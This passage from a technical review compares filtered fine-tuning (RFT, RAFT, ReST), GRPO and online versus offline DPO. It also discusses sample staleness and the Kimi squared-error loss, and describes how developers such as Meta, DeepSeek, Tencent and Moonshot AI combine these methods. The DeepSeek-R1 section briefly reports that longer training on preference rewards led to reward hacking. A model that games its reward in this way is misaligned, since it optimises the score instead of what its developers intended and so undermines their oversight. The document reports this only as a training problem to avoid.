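The registered comparison used curated problems, and GRPO drew more samples in it (19,200 against 14,016). On the easy and mixed sets, both methods drew 19,200 samples and GRPO still led by 8 to 9 points, but Chaudhry added those comparisons after seeing the test results.

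Chaudhry predicted that curating the problems for RFT would close most of its gap with GRPO, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated problems than with the full mixed set. Re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could shift accuracy by 2.3 points, so the drop is weak evidence that curation does harm. The result is still good evidence against the idea that problem selection explains GRPO's lead.

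A control run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, scored 63.7%, so GRPO's gain did not come from teaching the answer format. GRPO made the model reliable on problems it had solved only sometimes, but it did not enlarge the set of problems the model could solve. On 100 of the test problems, pass@64 was 98.0% for the starting model, 95.7% to 96.7% after GRPO, and 94.0% to 96.3% after one round of RFT.

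The models trained with GRPO also wrote longer answers, and any answer that reached the 4,352-token limit counted as wrong. On the main test, up to 10.3% of answers in a GRPO run and up to 3.3% in an RFT run reached the limit. Even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On the harder test set, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers reached the limit, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores.

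Three rounds of RFT, each sampling from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. That gain is close to the variation between machines, and the three-round version also trained for more steps. The remaining 7.7 points could come from learning from failures or from refreshing the samples 300 times instead of three, but GRPO also had a higher learning rate and more samples.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence. RAFT++, which resamples for every batch and trains only on successes, came within a point of GRPO on mathematics. This suggests that frequent resampling could close much of the gap, but that experiment used about 860,000 problems instead of 73. In the long programming runs by Decugis and colleagues, a similar successes-only method finished 8 points behind a balanced one. Resampling can't explain the difference because the two runs differed only in their advantages.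 Running RFT on Chaudhry's problems with 300 refreshes would distinguish between the two explanations, but nobody has reported doing so.

The RFT baseline was also weak, since one round barely changed the starting model's accuracy. RFT kept every correct sample, so only 595 of the 7,961 training examples in the mixed set came from hard problems, which accounted for most of GRPO's gain. Limiting the number of samples per problem might have narrowed the gap. The experiment used one synthetic task and one model, so it shows that this RFT recipe did worse than GRPO, but not how well filtered fine-tuning can do in general.

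### Online and offline training with the same loss

Studies of preference training better isolate the effect of sampling because they can keep the loss fixed and change only the source of the responses. In these studies, "online" means on-policy training and "offline" means training on a fixed dataset.

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 770 million parameters on four preference datasets. They used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, and a larger model in place of human judges. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally won more comparisons than offline training, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets.

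They then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When the order was random, the new model did little better than ordinary offline training on three of the datasets, although the responses were the same. Training on pairs from the final, much stronger online model did not close the gap either. So neither wider coverage nor better responses can fully explain the advantage of online training. Training seems to work better when the model is still likely to produce the responses it trains on. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, so the responses need not come from exactly the current version of the model.

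The earlier REBEL example suggests one reason fresh samples matter. Fitting only the pair B and C raised the probability of A, the worst response, to 0.55. Training on a fixed dataset without A would never correct this, but a model trained on its own samples would soon produce A and learn to avoid it.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument formally. If the example also included a response D that the reference model gives once in a million samples and that never appears in the comparisons, DPO's loss would still depend only on the ratios between A, B and C. A policy that answers D 99% of the time could therefore have the same loss as the optimum, even though its KL divergence from the reference model would be about 13.6. An online method with $\beta = 1$ would sample D, incur that penalty and move away from D, because no reward in the example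 exceeds 2.

They prove that DPO needs data that cover every possible policy, while online RLHF needs data that cover only policies near the reference model. They also tested a hybrid that adds a KL penalty, measured on fresh samples, to DPO. On summarization, it had a higher win rate and lower KL divergence than DPO. The fresh samples had no preference labels or reward scores, so part of their benefit comes just from seeing what the model now writes.

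In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how fresh the samples were by changing the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
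|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On chat, an interval of 100 was unstable, but intervals of 5 and 10 kept most of the gain. The Arena-Hard score dropped at an interval of 10, but the drop nearly disappeared with a different judge. Most of the benefit therefore came from refreshing at all. This is encouraging for ReST and other methods that sample in large rounds.

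Work from 2026 suggests that preference training works better on a model's own samples, but that imitation can work better on a fixed dataset. *CroCo* (2026), which studies preference training across languages, trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from a different model. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often absent, while the model's own responses helped in 10 of 14 settings. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), online DPO beat offline DPO for an image generator, but plain fine-tuning did much better on a fixed dataset than on the generator's own preferred images, because the dataset's images were better. RAFT and ReST also train by imitation, so fresh samples help them only if the best ones are good enough to copy.

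### Why online training can beat direct likelihood training

The advantage of online preference training over DPO is puzzling because its reward model learns from the same comparisons, and sampling from the policy adds no new human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions.

Their simplest case replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, so the best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. Suppose that reward models and policies are equally flexible, in the sense that every available reward model is the log-probability of some available policy, and the reverse. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the comparisons then selects the same function $\log \pi$ under either name. Optimising that reward gives

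$$e^{\log \pi(y)} = \pi(y),$$

which is the policy that direct training had already found. The result requires exact optimisation at both stages. A version with a reference model also requires that the best-fitting policies without any restriction are among those the network can represent. Unlike the theorem by Song, Swamy and colleagues, it holds whatever the coverage of the data. The two results rest on different assumptions: the equivalence lets the reward model be exactly as unconstrained as the policy, while the coverage theorem assumes a bounded reward and relies on a KL penalty measured on fresh samples.

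The equivalence did not hold in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same DPO loss, settings and human data for both routes. For the online route, they sampled 25 summaries per post and paired the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. The table gives win rates against human summaries.

| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2 | 30.5 |
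| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

"Online" here means one new batch, so continual refreshing can't explain the gain. Some of it might come from the larger quality gap between the best and worst of 25 samples, although Swamy and colleagues report that the advantage persisted when they changed how they sampled and labelled the pairs.

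Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and that networks need less data to learn simpler functions. A reward model trained on limited comparisons then learns a fairly simple rule. Online training searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO must use the same data to search among all policies. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy worked about as well for best-of-n as one the same size as the policy.

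If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, where offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons and online DPO won 23.2%. They also tried a reward that no simple rule can predict, based on word overlap with a hidden human summary. The overlap scores were 0.354 offline and 0.352 online.

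Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other causes. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and better coverage would lead to the same result. In the overlap test, the offline pairs already came from the model. The explanation is plausible, but the tests so far have not ruled out coverage.

The puzzle also mostly disappears when a verifier program supplies the reward, because each new answer it checks adds information that was not in the original data. The equivalence theorem therefore gives no reason to expect RFT to match GRPO on tasks like Chaudhry's.

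### Generation costs, staleness and reuse

Generating fresh responses takes most of the time in a training step, according to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes on-policy sampling as taking relatively few resources, but only in comparison with settings such as robotics, where each attempt requires a resource-intensive interaction with an environment. Language-model agents can have similar demands, which is why *OffSeeker* (2026) trains a research agent offline on about 21,000 pairs of its own earlier attempts.

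Many developers now use asynchronous training, in which some machines keep generating responses while others update the model. No machine has to wait for the longest response in a batch, but the responses become stale. A response's staleness is the number of times the model has been updated since the version that generated it.

Small amounts of staleness seem harmless. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that limits staleness to three updates. Fresh responses passed the verifier 58.9% of the time and those one update old 55.6%, but the gap vanished among problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems need longer responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when the model changes. The comparison shows that slightly stale responses are as good as fresh ones, although it does not directly test how well a model learns from them. A developer who discards the stalest responses may therefore be discarding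 the hardest problems, as *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns.

In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost accuracy at a staleness of 16 and collapsed at 32. A corrected method that controls the alignment between successive gradients scored 53.7% at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% for fully synchronised training, and stayed stable at 32.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes on small Llama models. The highest stable learning rate fell roughly as $1/S$, so refreshing every 16 updates instead of every 4 cuts it to about a quarter. Stability therefore depends roughly on how far the model moves between refreshes, not just on the number of updates. This may partly explain why Lanchantin and colleagues could wait 100 updates on mathematics, though they also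 used a different loss.

Above the stable limit, runs collapsed when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates reached a roughly fixed value. Halving the learning rate may therefore only double the number of updates before collapse, and a long period of rising reward does not prove that a run is stable.

PPO's probability ratio, which corrects for stale samples, can become extreme when it covers a whole response. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the ratio is about 21,000, and that response can dominate the update. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that clipping such ratios controls the variance but can introduce bias. Filtered fine-tuning needs no ratio, because a correct answer remains a valid example to imitate after the model has changed. It can overfit to old answers, but this is easier to detect than a sudden collapse.

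Developers can also generate fewer responses by storing them and training on them again. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) add stored responses to each fresh batch, favour those with large advantages and delete any that exceed an age limit. On five mathematics benchmarks and three model sizes, this method beat both plain GRPO and unselective reuse. *ReFlow* (2026) cautions that reuse alone does not guarantee faster training overall, because it also changes the balance of work between generation and updates.

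Reusing earlier samples can be especially valuable when successes are rare. ARPO, a method for agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds a stored success to a GRPO group only when every new attempt has failed. This gives the model a difference in reward within the group to learn from.

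## How model developers combine these methods with policy gradients

Most of the experiments so far compare one method with another. Developers of released models more often use several in sequence, with filtered fine-tuning and policy gradients serving different purposes. Some fine-tune on filtered samples before or between stages of reinforcement learning. Others follow filtered fine-tuning with a preference loss instead of PPO. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, uses a squared-error loss similar to REBEL's in its main reinforcement learning algorithm.

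### Filtering before and between stages of reinforcement learning

Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of its Llama 2 chat model in 2023. The first four used only rejection sampling, which is similar to RAFT. The latest model generated several responses to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned on the one that a reward model scored highest. For the fifth version, Meta then ran PPO from the fine-tuned checkpoint. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated responses for rejection sampling, and Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the best of them.

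In the early rounds, Meta trained only on samples from the previous version, and some skills got worse, such as writing rhymes in the third version. Meta fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier rounds. PPO raised the last version's helpfulness and safety scores on Meta's own reward models, but Meta did not report a run that used the same extra computation for another round of filtering.

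DeepSeek placed the filter between two stages of reinforcement learning when it trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025:

1. Fine-tune the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on thousands of long worked solutions.
2. Train with GRPO on mathematics, code, science and logic, using verifiers and a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Sample several solutions per problem from the resulting model and keep the correct ones, discarding those that mix languages or are hard to read. This left about 600,000 examples. Add about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and fine-tune the original base model on all 800,000.
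4. Train with GRPO again, adding reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Step 3 resembles a round of ReST-EM, which also restarts from the base model, but here the samples come from a model trained with a policy gradient. In step 4, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

DeepSeek later published scores for the checkpoint after each step.

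| Checkpoint | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| After first GRPO stage | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| After filtering and retraining | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| After second GRPO stage | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The model in the third row matches or beats the GRPO-trained model on all four benchmarks, although its own weights never went through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on filtered samples was evidently enough to pass on what GRPO had found. The results don't show whether filtering improved on GRPO, because the same step also added 200,000 examples of other kinds, and a four-point difference on AIME is about one problem. Most of the gain on the two chat benchmarks came in the last stage, when training began to use preference rewards.

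Tencent used nearly the same sequence in 2026 for a model that guides robots, described in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026). The first fine-tuning stage included a few tens of thousands of checked reasoning traces, to establish the format. GRPO with 16 samples per question then produced a stronger reasoner. That model wrote four solutions to each question in a large pool, and three filters reduced them to about a million examples:

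- The answer had to score above a threshold set for its type of task.
- A language model judged the reasoning and rejected solutions that were incoherent, repetitive or poorly grounded in the image.
- The selection favoured questions on which the retained solutions agreed on the final answer.

A fixed threshold makes more sense here than with a learned reward model, because many of the rewards measure something physical, such as how far a predicted box overlaps the correct one, so a given score means roughly the same thing on every image. Favouring agreement removes lucky guesses, but it also skews the data towards questions the model already finds easy. A model that solves a question 30% of the time has a 76% chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts, but less than a 1% chance of getting all four right. At a 90% success rate, the chance of getting all four right is 66%.

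Tencent fine-tuned the pre-trained checkpoint on the million examples, together with ordinary question-and-answer data, instead of continuing from the GRPO model. It said it did this because reinforcement learning leaves a model with a narrow distribution, which further fine-tuning would carry over. In the second GRPO stage, Tencent trained two specialists from the new checkpoint, one on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing at an object, and the other on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, which tend to benefit from longer reasoning. It then merged their weights into one model.

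### Filtering followed by a preference loss

For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta kept rejection sampling and dropped PPO. It ran six rounds of post-training. In each round, the best available model generated 10 to 30 responses per prompt, a reward model selected one, and Meta fine-tuned on the selected responses along with other data. Meta then applied DPO to human comparisons, mostly from the latest batch, whose responses came from the strongest models of the previous round. The compared responses were therefore fairly close to the current policy's outputs, though still not on-policy.

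Meta removed formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so DPO tries to raise and lower their probability at once, and Meta found that this conflict could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. Meta also added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, the same loss that RAFT uses, with a weight of 0.2. DPO constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so both can fall together, especially when the responses share much of their wording. The added loss keeps the preferred response's probability up. Jiang and colleagues describe related work that adds a fine-tuning loss to DPO specifically to reduce overoptimisation.

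Meta said it had also tried PPO, but that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, particularly at following precise instructions. It gave no scores for this comparison, which also predates the wide use of verifiers in post-training that changed the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. Meta trained Llama 4, released in April 2025, with light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO, explaining that too much fine-tuning or DPO before reinforcement learning had restricted the model's exploration. Later that year, the research institute Ai2 placed DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for its Olmo 3 reasoning models. Both developers used the preference loss alongside reinforcement learning, and none of the 2026 recipes described here uses it as a substitute.

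Jiang and colleagues see the same convergence more widely in the application studies they surveyed from 2023 to 2025, where pipelines that combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning became increasingly common.

### The squared-error loss in the Kimi models

Moonshot AI introduced its loss with Kimi k1.5 in January 2025. It starts from the same problem as REBEL: maximise reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$, where $\tau$ is REBEL's $1/\eta$. With $d(y)$ again standing for the log-ratio of the trained policy to $\pi_t$, the optimum satisfies

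$$\tau\, d(y) = r(y) - \tau \log Z.$$

REBEL removes $\log Z$ by subtracting two responses. The Kimi loss keeps one equation per response and replaces $\tau \log Z$ with the mean reward $\bar r$ of the $K$ responses to the prompt:

$$L_{\text{Kimi}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r_i - \bar r - \tau d_i\big)^2.$$

The substitution is accurate when $\tau$ is large. In the running example, the mean reward is 0.6, while $\tau \log Z$ is 0.62 at $\tau = 10$ and 0.84 at $\tau = 1$.

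To see exactly how this differs from REBEL, write $e_i = r_i - \tau d_i$ for what remains of each reward after subtracting the scaled log-ratio. REBEL's loss on a pair is $(e_i - e_j)^2$, and its average over all pairs in the group is proportional to the variance of the $e_i$. Since their mean is $\bar e = \bar r - \tau \bar d$, the Kimi loss splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{Kimi}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2}_{\text{REBEL over all pairs}} + \;\tau^2\, \bar d^{\,2}.$$

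The Kimi loss is the REBEL loss over the whole group plus a penalty on the average log-ratio. The penalty has no gradient at the start of a round, so the first step is the same as REBEL's.

The penalty matters later in the round. REBEL's loss doesn't change if every sampled response becomes less likely by the same factor, which can happen when probability moves to unsampled responses. The policy described earlier, which gives the rare response D 99% of the time but keeps the right ratios between A, B and C, has a REBEL loss of zero on samples that don't include D. Its average log-ratio on those samples is about −4.8, so at $\tau = 1$ the Kimi loss is about 24. REBEL's loss wouldn't reflect the change until the next round of samples.

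In exchange, the Kimi loss misses the KL-regularised optimum even with unlimited samples. Its targets in the example would multiply the probabilities of A, B and C by $e^{-0.6}$, $e^{0.4}$ and $e^{1.4}$, which would make them sum to 1.28. No policy can do that, so the fit has to compromise. If $w(y)$ is the ratio $\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_t(y)$, the best possible fit satisfies

$$\tau \log w(y) + \mu\, w(y) = r(y) - \bar r,$$

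where $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

| One exact round, τ = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Kimi loss | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

The term in $\log w$ comes from the KL penalty. The term in $w$ is the one a $\chi^2$ penalty would add, and it grows fastest for the responses whose probability rises most, so it holds C back more than B. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) calls this effect implicit regularization. This regularization could help when the reward model overrates a rare response, for the same reason the $\chi^2$ penalty helped best-of-n.

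Moonshot AI reused the loss for a model with a trillion parameters. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes large-scale synthesis of data for agents, followed by a joint reinforcement learning stage. An independent summary confirms that the policy optimisation is the same as in k1.5.

The version in *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) has moved further from REBEL. For each token, with $\rho$ as the ratio of new to old probability and $A = r - \bar r$, it maximises

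$$\mathrm{Clip}(\rho,\, \alpha,\, \beta)\,A - \tau (\log \rho)^2,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ limit the ratio. The squared penalty now applies to each token separately instead of to the whole response, and this changes the target. For small changes inside the clip, each token's best log-ratio is about $A/2\tau$, so the target for a response grows with its length. With $A = 0.4$ and $\tau = 20$, it is 1 for 100 tokens and 10 for 1,000. The earlier loss set it at $A/\tau = 0.02$ for both. A regression on relative reward would give two equally good responses the same target, so this is better described as a clipped policy gradient with a squared penalty.

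The clip also differs from PPO's. PPO's clip takes effect only when a token has already moved in the direction the advantage favours, so PPO would still push down a token in a bad response that had become twice as likely. K2.5 sets the policy gradient to zero for any token outside the range and leaves the squared penalty to pull it back. Moonshot AI introduced the clip because the software for generating responses and the software for training compute slightly different probabilities, which makes samples more off-policy than they appear. It found the clip essential for stability on long tasks with many tool calls.

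Moonshot AI also still uses filtering to train its Kimi models. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tuned K2.5 on responses from K2, K2 Thinking and in-house specialist models. These responses had first gone through human annotation and several stages of verification. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes K2.5's July 2026 successor, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that also went through reinforcement learning, on general, agentic and coding tasks.

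### Evidence about individual stages

A strong released model shows that its recipe works at scale, but not how much each part contributed. K2.5 scored 96.1% on AIME 2025 and 76.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, so a squared log-ratio penalty is compatible with training a very capable trillion-parameter model. The penalty's effect on those scores is hard to isolate because developers change the base model, data and rewards between versions, and a full run is too expensive to repeat with one stage removed. Similarly, Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 averaged 65.6 over 38 benchmarks, compared with 57.2 for a smaller predecessor, but it also had a new language model, a new vision encoder and more training data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the filtering stage.

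Developers sometimes test single components. For K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI found that a reward scheme alternating between limited and unlimited response lengths cut output by 25–30% with almost no drop in performance. For k1.5, it compared its loss function with ReST and found that ReST needed more samples to reach the same accuracy. Moonshot AI attributed this to ReST's failure to learn from wrong answers. GRPO also learns from wrong answers, so the result is stronger evidence for learning from them than for using squared error.

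DeepSeek also compared reinforcement learning with plain fine-tuning on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples from R1's pipeline. But fine-tuning had the advantage of a much stronger teacher model, which a developer at the frontier would first have to produce.

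The cleanest test of a filter before reinforcement learning used a much smaller system. In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2027) trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict a shopper's next purchase. GPT-5.4 wrote five pieces of reasoning for each purchase history, and a scoring model measured how much each one raised the log-probability of the item the shopper bought next. The researchers fine-tuned on one piece per history, varying only the rule for selecting it, and then ran the same GRPO stage each time. The table gives results for video games. NDCG@10 gives more credit the higher the correct item ranks among the top ten.

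| Reasoning kept for fine-tuning | Correct item ranked first | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.4% | 0.0587 |
| First one that helped | 2.5% | 0.0594 |
| The one that helped most | 4.4% | 0.0746 |

The pass-or-fail filter had almost no effect because 94% of the candidates passed it. Choosing the best of five candidates improved NDCG@10 by about a quarter, and the advantage remained after GRPO. The result favours RAFT's ranking over RFT's filter when most samples pass.

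The size of the benefit is less certain. When the researchers kept the best-of-five data but had GRPO reward only an exact match, NDCG@10 fell to 0.0561, below the score for randomly chosen data with the better reward. A good filter didn't compensate for a poor reward in the next stage. The table also doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs. Because the candidates came from a stronger model, it doesn't show how much a model gains from filtering its own samples either.

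The leading closed models can't be classified. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, beyond team members' statements that they used reinforcement learning to improve its chain of thought. That description is too broad to identify the method, since it would also fit DeepSeek-R1, Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 and every Kimi model since k1.5.
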